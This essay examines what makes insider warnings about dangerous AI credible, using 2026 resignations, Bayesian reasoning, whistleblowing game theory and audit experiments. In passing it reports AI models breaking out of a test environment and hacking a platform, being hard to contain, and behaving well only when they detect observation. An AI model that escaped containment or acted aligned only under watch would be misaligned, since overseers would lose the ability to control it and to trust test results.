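# What Determines Whether Insider Warnings About Dangerous AI Capabilities Are Believed

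## What insiders warn about and what it means to believe them

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". His post on X drew roughly 1 million views in two days. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned with a post warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post passed 100 million views within days, and U.S. senators from both parties responded within about 48 hours.

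Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports the view counts and adds that more senior people had said much the same thing at least four times since 2023. Since the argument was not new, something else must have changed to draw this attention.

Both posts were insider warnings, which are claims by current or former employees or contractors that their organisation's work is more dangerous than outsiders know. A few companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, build the most capable AI systems and do much of that work in private, so their staff can see a danger well before anyone else could. A warning's receiver is whoever has to judge it, whether a manager, a board, a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or a member of the public. Receivers usually have to decide whether to believe a warning without having seen any of what the insider saw.

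### Capability claims, safeguard claims and forecasts

A capability claim is about what a system can already do, so the right way to prove it is to test the system. Suppose an engineer tells a senator's office that an unreleased model can break into a hospital's patient records without human help, given only the hospital's name. Somebody can build a copy of a hospital network, give the model the name and see whether it gets in. If it does, the senator no longer needs to care who the engineer is or why she came forward. The senator learns less from a failed attempt, since the model might have succeeded with better instructions or more computing time.

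A safeguard claim holds that a protection is missing, failed or was bypassed, or that someone broke a rule. Suppose a contractor reports that his company's policy requires outside testing before any model gets access to the internet, and that managers waived the requirement to meet a launch date. The contractor needs the policy, the access log and the email granting the waiver, because testing the model would not show whether managers waived the requirement. Real warnings of this kind sometimes come with documents. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which OpenAI staff worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Such emails show that employees were worried and when, but the monitoring logs would be better evidence of whether the monitoring fell short.

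A forecast is a claim about what future systems will do, or how likely a disaster is. Suppose a researcher estimates a one-in-five chance that systems trained within three years will escape human control. She has no test to run or document to leak that would confirm this. The receiver can ask only for her argument, meaning her premises, the steps between them, and what she would have to observe to change her mind. Her inside access helps less than one might expect, because she knows the recent trend and what her colleagues predict, but not what future systems will do.

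The AI critic Gary Marcus applied this distinction to Coxon's post in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He argued that about three years at the two companies qualified Coxon to testify to what people there think, but gave him no special authority on how a machine would exterminate a species. Coxon's own account fits that reading. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what the pressure to race would do later, so his warning is mainly a forecast.

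Most warnings mix capability claims, safeguard claims and forecasts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who between them made all three. They said that the companies hold models far more powerful than the public ones, that those models have been hard to contain in internal tests, and that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A reader who accepts the capability claim on good grounds can come to trust the forecast too, without noticing that it needs its own support. Someone who finds talk of extinction silly may just as easily dismiss the containment problem along with it.

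### Noticed, believed, acted on, shown right

Saying that a warning "got through" can mean four different things, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

View counts measure only whether people noticed a post, and only roughly. According to X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who sees a post adds a view, including its author, and someone who opens it on the web and again on a phone adds two. X's developer documentation defines an impression as one appearance of the post on a user's screen. A post with 100 million views was therefore seen by fewer than 100 million people, some of whom scrolled past it and some of whom mocked it.

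A warning's reach also grows through what Lichtenberg, borrowing from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, calls an "availability cascade", in which repeating a claim makes it seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. False claims spread this way as easily as true ones, so Coxon's hundredfold lead in reach over Sharma is no reason to think he is more credible. Lichtenberg attributes the gap mostly to timing. American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving, and by September a warning about AI companies reached a public that already resented them.

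In October 2025, eleven months before Coxon posted anything, 53% of 1,770 American adults surveyed by Yahoo News and YouGov thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Politico poll as evidence that most Americans believed the AI leaders' message, but that majority may well have existed already. A later poll, covered in International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), gave a figure about twenty points higher than the 2025 survey. The difference can't be used to measure Coxon's effect, because fearing a threat is weaker than judging destruction likely, and because OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face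 in July.

Acting on a warning is different from believing it. Within about two weeks of the post, lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban "superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability, and to create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Congress as a whole did little, judging by CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The White House issued an executive order and reached an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with the companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies kept training stronger models (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*).

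Believing a warning and acting on it don't always go together. A regulator who thinks a claim is probably false may still send an inspector, because a visit takes little effort. A citizen who is fully convinced may do nothing because she doesn't know what to do, a complaint Forlini (2026) made about Coxon's post.

Confirmation that a warning was right takes longest, and sometimes it never comes. OpenAI staff were raising concerns about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). In October 2026 the company disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room, and a number of former employees were not surprised. The device shows that somebody got past security, but not which of the earlier complaints were sound.

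Forecasts are even harder to check. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as their makers intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. A decade without such a disaster would be consistent with his estimate. A warning can also look mistaken because people acted on it in time to prevent the disaster.

### Who has to judge, and what a true warning would cost them

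| Receiver | What they can check | What they stand to lose if the warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Logs, test results, the insider's colleagues | A launch date, a bonus, their own record if they approved the work |
| Board | What management hands over, and what an investigator it hires can find | Company value, and legal cover once it knows |
| Regulator | Papers and testimony it has the power to demand; seldom the model itself | Credibility, if it let the work pass earlier |
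| Legislator | Testimony, and the opinions of staff and outside experts | Donors, local investment, a favoured policy |
| Journalist | Leaked documents, second sources, the company's reply | Little, since a true warning is a story; the danger lies in printing a false one |
| Member of the public | Released models, published reports, other people's reactions | Their safety, and perhaps savings or a tool they rely on |

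The people best placed to check a warning tend to have the most reason to hope there is nothing to find. A manager at an AI company can check the access log right away but may have a launch to protect. The New York City Council members who heard Coxon testify in October (Jamaica Observer, *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower*, 2026) had no launch to protect and no means of inspecting a model. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, thought the average member of Congress likely had little idea what was going on in AI.

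The most obvious explanations for why one warning succeeds and another fails are the type of evidence the insider offers, the insider's institutional position, and the way the media frame the story. Evidence can hardly explain why Coxon's warning got more attention than Sharma's, since neither post relied on a document or a test that a stranger could check. Sharma had the stronger position at Anthropic, having been there since 2023 and led his team from its formation, as Landymore reported in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. Coxon was a newcomer there, though he had spent more than two years at OpenAI. Framing is a more promising explanation. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* treated Sharma's letter as a joke and dwelt on his plan to study poetry, whereas Coxon got a grave television interview with Anderson Cooper. But this is only one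 pair of cases, and it concerns attention, the least demanding of the four outcomes.

A fourth possible factor is the receiver's own interest. In September 2026 President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that only China was happy about the resistance to AI and data centres, as ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Stocks slipped that same morning on the prospect of a slower build-out. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, agreed with the president that the alarm was excessive. They may be right, but both men had a large stake in the answer, and an observer should discount their verdict much as they would that of an insider with something to sell. Interest can also make people too ready to believe a warning. Someone fighting a data centre near their home, for example, has their own reasons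 to find Coxon persuasive.

### Why outsiders struggle to judge AI

People can inspect a bridge that an engineer says is cracked, but AI insiders are often warning about a model that nobody outside the company can use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one such system, which Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and other work while the company had no plans to release it. Sometimes an unreleased model's results become public. Mills recounts that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, but dangerous capabilities seldom produce evidence that is so easy to check.

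Some of the evidence is secret for commercial reasons, and some would be hazardous to publish. For example, an insider who posted a model's output to prove that it can design a pathogen would also be publishing the design. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advise that specific vulnerabilities go first to the people able to fix them, which is sensible but means that the public hears about them late. They cite a 2024 index of how much major developers disclose, in which the average score was 47% for the risks of their models and 31% for what they do to reduce those risks, so the public had less of the information needed to assess a claim about safeguards.

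Access alone would not solve the problem. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, whom Wright quotes, argued in September 2026 that models have become so good at recognising when people are watching that they will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not. If he is right, good behaviour under test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. The receiver of a warning also cannot simply defer to the experts, because they disagree about how probable the severe risks are, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. Mills found the same split inside the companies, where some staff think the control problem can be fixed and others want to stop training new models altogether.

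### The suspicion that danger talk is marketing

Another, odder difficulty is that an AI company, unlike a chemical company, might gain from a rumour that its product could kill everyone.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses the word "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power, and complains that journalists seldom asked Coxon for evidence. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who talk of extinction are presenting their work as supremely important and deserving of unprecedented investment. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, contends that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everybody else.

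In the most careful version of this argument, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that AI companies need enormous amounts of capital, so they need investors to think they are selling the most powerful technology in history. A technology that could end the species would fit that description. On this account, warnings help the sale whether or not the speaker means them to, so nobody has to be lying. Marcus likewise thinks that each round of alarm has brought in more venture capital.

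Coxon anticipated the charge, writing that his post was "not a marketing stunt", and he told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, so he kept a financial stake in the industry, though a smaller one. Share prices don't clearly show whether warnings help AI companies. Stocks fell when technology leaders called for a slowdown in September, but Anthropic had a record-breaking stock market debut in November, after its chief executive had spent the autumn warning about the pace of AI. Too many other factors were moving share prices to isolate the effect of the warnings in either case.

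The suspicion that warnings are marketing should apply less to claims about missing safeguards than to the other two kinds. Claims that a model is highly capable, or that it will decide the fate of humanity, make the product look impressive. An admission that the company skipped monitoring does not. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) describes how both companies, before their share sales, were trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. A safeguard claim undermines that assurance to governments. The marketing theory is therefore a good reason to discount a chief executive's talk of awesome power, some reason to discount an employee who holds shares, and hardly any reason to discount a contractor with a log file.

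Even where the theory applies, it is about motive, and Serazio grants that a risk can be both real and good advertising. Motive matters when the receiver has only the insider's word, because it affects the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Motive matters far less when there is checkable evidence, which the receiver can test without trusting the insider.

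### Believing the right warnings

False warnings can halt useful work, ruin colleagues who are wrongly accused and draw attention away from true warnings. This damage is easy to overlook, and disbelief can seem like the only failure, because people mostly remember the insiders who turned out to be right.

Suppose a regulator receives ten warnings in a year, and two are true. If she believes all ten, she catches both dangers but also pursues eight that do not exist. If she believes none, she is right about eight warnings but misses both dangers. If she believes four, including the two true ones, she catches both dangers and pursues only two false warnings, which is the best of the three results. Pressing recipients to be more trusting would only move them towards believing every warning. To get the best result, they need a way to tell true warnings from false ones.

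## How a listener should weigh a claim that cannot be checked

A receiver who cannot check a warning can still work out how far it should move her. The tool is Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It comes down to one multiplication if she states her belief as odds:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a company's new model could do serious damage. An employee then warns her that it could. She estimates that she would receive such a warning 30% of the time if the danger were real and 10% if it were not, since people misread tests and bear grudges. The likelihood ratio is 30/10, or 3, so her odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

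Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such companies, 10 have a dangerous model and 90 do not. Warnings come from 3 of the 10 and 9 of the 90, so 3 of the 12 warnings are true.

| What the regulator receives | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One bare warning | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| The same warning, repeated by a colleague who heard it from the first employee | barely above 3 | barely above 3 to 9 | barely above 25% |
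| Two independent warnings | 3 × 3 = 9 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| A document | 30 | 30 to 9 | about 77% |

The document has a higher ratio because forged or misread documents are rarer than mistaken remarks. Two warnings have a higher ratio only if the second is corroboration, meaning support from someone whose knowledge does not come from the first source. A colleague who heard the story over lunch would repeat it whether or not it was true. Many real cases fall in between, such as two engineers who ran separate tests with the same faulty software. Mills's sources are much stronger evidence if each saw a containment failure than if most had heard about the same one.

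A listener's belief before the warning matters as much as the warning itself. A sceptic who begins at 1% and applies the same ratio of 3 ends at about 3%, while someone who begins at 50% ends at 75%. The two can agree about how credible the employee is and still disagree about whether to worry.

The absence of a warning is also evidence. By the regulator's figures, the chance of hearing no warning is 70% if the model is dangerous and 90% if it is safe, so hearing none should lower her estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 8%. This holds only if employees feel free to speak.

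### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without sacrifice and that nobody can verify. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such statements are sometimes believable, but not generally. Much depends on whether speaker and listener want the same thing. If an engineer and her manager both want a launch delayed only if there is a bug, she can tell him there is a bug and he can believe her. An employee who wants the company shut down whatever the tests show would give the same warning either way, so his warning has a likelihood ratio of 1. Most insiders are somewhere between the two. A later survey, also titled *Cheap Talk*, in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, reports that more biased experts generally provide noisier information, though the listener can do better by asking additional experts.

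An insider can also offer stronger evidence than talk alone by sending a costly signal. This is an act, such as giving up pay, that someone who did not believe the claim would be less willing to perform. That difference in willingness matters more than the size of the loss. An employee who resigns in protest has given up little if they already have a better-paid job waiting or expect a book contract.

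A claim is also more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. A safety manager who reports that her own team skipped a test damages her record, and it's hard to see why she would say so if it were false. A rival company's executive who makes the same allegation gains from it whether or not it is true.

However, a sacrifice shows only that the insider is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. Suppose 60% of the people in a certain job would come to believe a model was dangerous if it were, and 20% would believe it even if it were not, because they have read the same arguments and talk mostly to each other. A sacrifice can at most prove that this employee is one of the believers. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, so the regulator's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to no more than 25%, however much the employee gave up. Coxon left shares behind,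 and Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his equity when he left OpenAI in 2024. A listener can reasonably conclude that both men meant what they said, but still has to ask how well they judged the risk.

Large workforces make this worse. If a company has 2,000 employees and each has a 1-in-500 chance of becoming sincerely alarmed about a harmless model, there is a 98% chance that at least one will. One sincere warning from such a company is therefore weak evidence. A listener would learn more by finding out what share of the people who ran the relevant tests agree.

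Paying people to report makes it harder to judge their sincerity by what they sacrifice. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends financial rewards, along with protection and anonymity, based on cases from 1978 to 2020. A reward may bring in people who would otherwise keep quiet, but it also makes speaking up less of a sacrifice. Paying only after investigators confirm the claim mostly solves this, because someone who knows that a claim is false has little hope of collecting, but it doesn't screen out people who are sincerely mistaken.

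### Detail that somebody could check

An employee who says "the access log for 3 March shows the model online before the outside testers had signed off" deserves more belief than one who says "the safety testing was a sham", even before anyone opens the log. The first employee has taken a risk of being proved wrong that the second has avoided.

*Lie Detection* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2022) works out when this reasoning holds. It starts from a finding in psychology that people who judge honesty from faces and gestures are right about 54% of the time, little better than chance, while people who look for verifiable details are right about 70% of the time. In the paper's model, a suspect gives a judge either a precise account or a vague one. A precise account takes effort to invent, and the judge can check it more reliably. A suspect caught lying faces an extra penalty.

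The judge gains on balance from listening only if a guilty suspect would not dare to give a false precise account if he knew the judge would check it. When that condition holds, innocent suspects are always precise and guilty ones only sometimes, so precision is evidence of innocence and the judge needs to check only occasionally. When it fails, guilty suspects can be as precise as they like. Once the condition holds, a harsher penalty adds no further information because the judge responds by checking less, but more reliable checking does help because guilty suspects lie less often.

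Specific details make an insider's warning about AI more credible only to the extent that someone may eventually check them against the company's records. If the company can keep outsiders away from those records indefinitely, a liar can supply dates and file names with little fear of being caught.

An honest insider may also have reasons to be vague that the innocent suspect lacks. She may have signed a confidentiality agreement, the detail may itself be hazardous, or it may identify her because only three people attended the meeting she describes. A listener should therefore give detail more weight in her favor than vagueness against her. The model fits the company's reply better, since the company is the accused and usually holds the records. A company that answers a specific allegation with "we take safety seriously" could easily have been more precise.

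### Why reports dry up

So far the insider has been free to speak. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study what happens when the accused can threaten retaliation for reporting. Their game has a principal who wants to stop misconduct but cannot see it, an agent who may misbehave, and a monitor who sees what the agent does. In an AI setting, these could be a regulator, a manager and an employee. The game has four steps.

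1. The regulator commits to two inspection rates, one for when she receives a report and one for when she does not.
2. The manager decides whether to break the rules, and lets the employee know what he will do to her if inspectors arrive.
3. The employee, who has seen what he did, reports him or stays silent.
4. Inspectors come or stay away, at the rates the regulator announced. If they come, the manager carries out his threat.

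If the regulator inspects only after receiving a report, the inspectors' arrival proves to the manager that the employee talked, even though he never sees the report. He can therefore threaten to end her career if inspectors ever come. The threat keeps her silent, so he never has to carry it out, and the regulator receives no complaints about the company.

If the regulator inspects 20% of the time without a report and 60% of the time with one, an inspection is three times as likely after a report. The manager then faces the same calculation as the regulator did at the start. If he thought there was a 10% chance that the employee would report him, the arrival of inspectors should raise that only to 25%, so the employee can plausibly deny having reported him.

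Chassang and Padró i Miquel give example payoffs that show how much this changes. The manager gains 5 by breaking the rules, loses 10 if an inspection catches him, and loses 20 for each unit of harm he inflicts on the employee. The employee gains 4 from an inspection that follows her truthful report, and 1 from one that happens even though she stayed silent.

When inspections follow only reports, the manager can silence her by threatening any harm above 4, and he keeps his 5. Under the 20% and 60% rule, he has to threaten more than 5.5, because she might be punished even if she says nothing. He also has to carry out the threat whenever a routine inspection arrives. If she stays silent, he loses on average at least 0.2 × (10 + 20 × 5.5) = 24. If she reports, he loses on average 0.6 × 10 = 6. Both losses exceed the 5 he would gain by breaking the rules, so he follows them.

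Whether the employee can speak safely depends on the ratio between the inspection rate after a report and the rate without one. With these payoffs, a regulator that inspected after every report would also need to inspect about 10% of the time without one to stop this manager from silencing the employee. The cheapest policy that keeps the manager honest is to inspect after only half of all reports and about 5% of the time without one. Ignoring some reports lets the regulator make fewer routine inspections without raising the ratio. Chassang and Padró i Miquel concede that a government may not want people to see it ignoring complaints.

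They also prove that the number of complaints under any single policy is compatible with any amount of misconduct, because employees may be silent when there is nothing to report or when they are afraid to report it. A regulator can learn more by changing the policy. If it doubles both rates, say from 10% and 30% to 20% and 60%, the ratio is still 3, so employees who see the same conduct are as willing to report it as before. If complaints then fall from 30% of companies to 18%, at least 12% of companies must have changed their behaviour. This method needs a large number of companies, though, and only a few build the most capable AI systems.

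Some evidence suggests that the mechanism also works in practice. Until 2004, the British panel that polices company accounts investigated only after complaints, and it received about 4 a year. It then began routine investigations as well, and complaints rose to about 50 a year. Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer this only as an anecdote, because European accounting standards were changing in the same period.

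A field experiment provides stronger support. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by telephone. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so managers who obtained the data could not tell who had really complained. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290% from 1.5%, and reports of sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%. Reports of threatening behaviour, which workers had been more willing to disclose when asked directly, rose by only 45%. In laboratory tests for *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2019), Chassang and Zehnder also found that this method got more information than direct questions, although false accusations left a small, persistent bias.

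The survey method is better for estimating rates than for judging single cases. If the software records 20% of answers as complaints whatever the worker says, and 24% of the records are complaints, then 5% of workers must have meant to complain. But only about one in five recorded complaints is genuine. A company could use the 5% figure to decide whether it has a harassment problem. A single recorded complaint about a particular model might justify a visit from a regulator, but the regulator could not use it to decide whether the model is dangerous.

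This model applies to AI more directly than the others in this section, at least for safeguard claims. If only a handful of people know that a manager waived a test, leaving a name off the report does not protect the person who made it once inspectors ask about that test. A company may also monitor its staff's communications, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that employees report in person at a building secured by the inspecting side. If every employee went, a visit would not reveal who had reported something, but the paper notes that this may be impractical for suppliers with around 100,000 employees.

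The protection has a drawback, which is that it shields malicious employees as much as honest ones. It also does nothing for someone like Coxon, who wanted everyone to know who was speaking.

### Who speaks first, and who waits

Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, study accusations of sexual misconduct, which often leaves no physical evidence. They ask whether a listener can learn anything from an accusation when honest and dishonest accusers have the same things to gain and lose by speaking, so the listener can't tell them apart by what they sacrifice. They find that timing can distinguish true accusers from false ones, because offenders tend to reoffend.

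In Lee and Suen's model, an accused person may have harmed someone in each of two periods, and the authorities act only if they receive two reports. This gives people a reason to wait for someone else to report first, since a lone report achieves nothing and reporting is burdensome. But a first report also encourages the second person to come forward, so more people report at once when they expect that a second person exists. A true victim has more reason to expect this than a liar does. In one example, victims put the chance of a second person at 30% and liars put it at 10%, and about 22% of victims report at once, compared with 8% of liars.

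Delay counts against a report, because liars are more likely than victims to wait for someone else to go first. The effect is small in this example. If victims and liars are equally common, the formulas give a likelihood ratio of about 8 for two prompt reports and about 7 when the second is delayed.

In the same model, information escrow makes matched reports weaker evidence. An escrow system holds a report sealed until someone else names the same person. One such system, Callisto, was in use at eight American universities by late 2017. Escrow removes the reason to wait, so every victim and every liar files immediately. Timing then no longer helps distinguish them, and the likelihood ratio of two matched reports falls from about 8 to 3. "Once you seal an allegation, you kill the encouragement effect," Lee said in the American Economic Association's *Breaking the silence* (2020).

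Escrow brings many more cases to the authorities. With the same numbers, when a guilty person has two victims, both reports reach the authorities about 40% of the time without escrow and every time with it. For two liars, the figure rises from about 16% to 100%. An office that responds to a match with an inspection might accept more false reports in return for more true ones. An office that acts only on a ratio above 3 would get no reports through escrow, because nobody would bother to file.

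Warnings about safeguards may often involve something like a repeat offender, since a manager who waived one test to meet a deadline has probably waived others. A dangerous capability is a single fact about a model, not a series of offences. But an honest insider who reports one can still expect confirmation, because colleagues who ran the same tests saw the same results, while someone who invented a result can't count on anyone to confirm it. Listeners should therefore give some credit to the first person who reports a dangerous capability, too.

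Speaking up early adds much less credibility to a forecast than to an accusation. Someone who expects a catastrophe by 2030 will expect like-minded colleagues to join in whether or not the forecast is right. Delay also looks less opportunistic in an AI company. Employees may be waiting for shares to vest or for legal advice, and Lee and Suen note that reporting can become much easier once the accuser has left the firm.

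### When asking for a second accuser backfires

*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) shows how requiring a second accuser before acting can weaken the accusations themselves. Many organisations would prefer to wait for a second accuser, and the table above seems to support them, since two independent warnings took the regulator to 50%. Pei and Strulovici model an offender who acts strategically, whereas Lee and Suen's offender mostly follows habit.

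A potential offender who knows that one accusation will not get him punished but two will, and that the punishment is severe, offends against at most one employee. An employee who witnesses misconduct can therefore infer that her colleague probably witnessed none. She expects to be the only accuser, to fail, and to face the retaliation that follows a failed accusation, so she tends to keep quiet. An employee who saw nothing but holds a grudge has more reason to think that her colleague saw something and will speak, so she is more willing to accuse him. As the punishment grows, the two kinds of employee come to report at nearly the same rate.

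Suppose true witnesses end up accusing 12% of the time and others 10%. Each accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and two together have a ratio of 1.44, less than half the ratio for the single bare warning at the start of this section. In this model, adding more potential witnesses makes the problem worse, because the judge comes to require accusations from all of them. Remedies include judging each accusation separately, lowering the punishment, and compensating an accuser when no one else comes forward.

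A later version, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021), qualifies the argument. Requiring two accusers does stop the offender from committing several offences, and is the better rule when false accusations are common or wrongful convictions must be very rare. Otherwise it is better to let the chance of conviction rise in proportion to the number of accusers.

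A simpler drawback of the rule is that it misses isolated victims. In the clothing factories that Boudreau and colleagues studied, a team with one victim had a second victim of the same kind of harassment between 8% and 17% of the time, so waiting for two would have missed most cases.

Whether the argument applies to an AI warning depends on whether somebody can control how many people see the problem. A manager who waives a test can arrange for only one engineer to find out, but anyone with access to a model who runs the right test will see what it can do. A listener can therefore reasonably ask for a second tester before believing a capability claim, but should be slower to demand a second witness to a missing safeguard.

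None of these games fits forecasts well. In each game, the accused either did something or did not, and the accuser knows which. A forecaster has seen no offence, and inspectors can't check an event that hasn't happened yet.

### Warnings that do not come true

At a probability of 25%, three in four warnings will be false, but a regulator may still be right to act on all of them. Acting makes sense when the probability of danger, multiplied by the harm that action would prevent, exceeds the cost of acting. An inspection that costs $1 million and could prevent $100 million of damage is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. Halting the project at a cost of $60 million to prevent the same damage would require a probability above 60%, a level that only the document reaches in the earlier table.

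A few false alarms should therefore reduce trust in a source, but not eliminate it. If each of an insider's warnings has a 25% chance of being true, three in a row will be false 42% of the time. If the warnings are worthless, and leave the regulator's estimate at her original 10%, three in a row will be false 73% of the time. Three false alarms are thus less than twice as likely from a worthless source as from the insider whose warnings are true a quarter of the time.

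When a forecast event has not happened, how much a listener should lower her confidence in the forecast depends on how strongly the forecaster expected the event by now. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that he is right to put the risk of disaster at 20% a year, and that disaster is very unlikely if he is wrong. If he is right, three years would pass without disaster about half the time, so her confidence should fall to about 15%. If he had predicted a 10% chance over a whole decade, the same three years should lower it only to about 24%. She would learn faster by asking him which smaller events he expects first, and by when.

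A quiet year is little evidence either way if people acted on the warning. Suppose an engineer reports a flaw, the company repairs it, and nothing bad happens. If the flaw was dangerous, the repair prevented the harm, and if it was harmless, there was no harm to prevent. A quiet year is about equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the regulator should keep her earlier estimate. People who disliked the warning will still call it a false alarm, and its supporters will say it averted a disaster. The same happens in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's game when the regulator chooses her rates well. The manager behaves, the employee has nothing to report and the inspectors find nothing, so the inspections look like a waste of money.

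A company can avoid this loss of evidence by running the engineer's test on the original model and copying the logs before making the repair.

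## Experiments on which reports investigators find credible

Bayes' rule shows how a listener ought to weigh a warning. Accounting researchers and psychologists have run experiments to find out how people actually do it, some of them on professionals who judge such reports for a living. Those professionals nearly always read about accounting fraud. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of every public company (the board members who oversee its accounts) to set up an anonymous channel for complaints about accounting, and researchers wanted to know whether anyone would believe those complaints.

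### A retracted experiment

One early experiment is no longer usable as evidence. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) described an experiment in which 83 experienced audit committee members read an allegation that executives had falsified their company's accounts. The allegation came through an anonymous or non-anonymous channel and posed a high or low threat to the committee member's own reputation. Members reportedly found anonymous reports and reports that threatened their reputations less credible, and allocated less money to investigating them.

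The journal retracted the paper in 2015. According to the retraction notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), James Hunton had generated the data and, when asked, did not supply evidence that they were valid. Bentley University, his former employer, had already found that he falsified data in two other papers. Page wrote in *Statement from Provost Michael J. Page* that Hunton had acted alone and that his co-authors on those papers had accepted his data because of his international reputation. Jacob Rose told Retraction Watch that he had recommended the retraction a day or two after receiving Bentley's report. Retraction Watch eventually counted at least 37 retractions for Hunton.

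The journal found that nobody could confirm these particular data, not that Hunton invented them. Whether or not he did, the experiment gives no reason to believe either of its findings. Rose had already used the findings to call for an independent third party to judge allegations, in a press release from his university at the time, University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds*. That may be a good idea, but it needs other evidence.

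### What anonymity costs

Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012), in *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, asked similar questions of 79 heads and deputy heads of internal audit, the department that checks a company's own controls. People in these roles often investigate allegations themselves. Guthrie cites a 2006 survey in which they followed up anonymous allegations at 71% of the companies sampled.

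The participants read a case about false financial reporting, with either an anonymous or a non-anonymous source, and rated the anonymous reports significantly less credible. Rose co-wrote both this paper and the retracted one, and Guthrie adapted the case from the earlier experiment, so this is not a replication by an independent team, though it uses different participants and data.

In *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*, a summary of her dissertation, Guthrie (2008) reports that participants set aside about as much for investigating anonymous reports as for the others, despite their doubts. Their comments suggested that they had deliberately ignored their own credibility ratings and meant to investigate fully. Guthrie contrasted them with the stingier directors in Hunton and Rose's experiment, but that contrast no longer holds because the experiment was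 retracted.

In *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system* (Young, 2015), a separate team later measured how much anonymity reduces a report's credibility. The team recruited participants through associations of compliance officers, fraud examiners, accountants and internal auditors, and received 301 usable responses. Each participant played an outside consultant to Vitrum, a fictitious maker of coated glass. An employee alleged that the chief executive planned to backdate invoices and shipping papers so that about $2 million of sales from early 2015 would count towards 2014, when Vitrum's entire revenue was about $8 million.

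Young varied whether the employee gave a name and how the exchange with the company's investigator went. Each participant read one of the ten resulting transcripts, rated the report's credibility from 0 to 100, and decided how much of a $100,000 budget to spend investigating it.

| What the employee sent | Anonymous | Named | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the detail in one message | 72.7 | 78.3 | 5.6 |
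| All the detail, then a reply that added nothing | 78.5 | 77.5 | −1.0 |
| Half the detail, the other half when asked, then a reply that added nothing | 73.8 | 81.0 | 7.2 |
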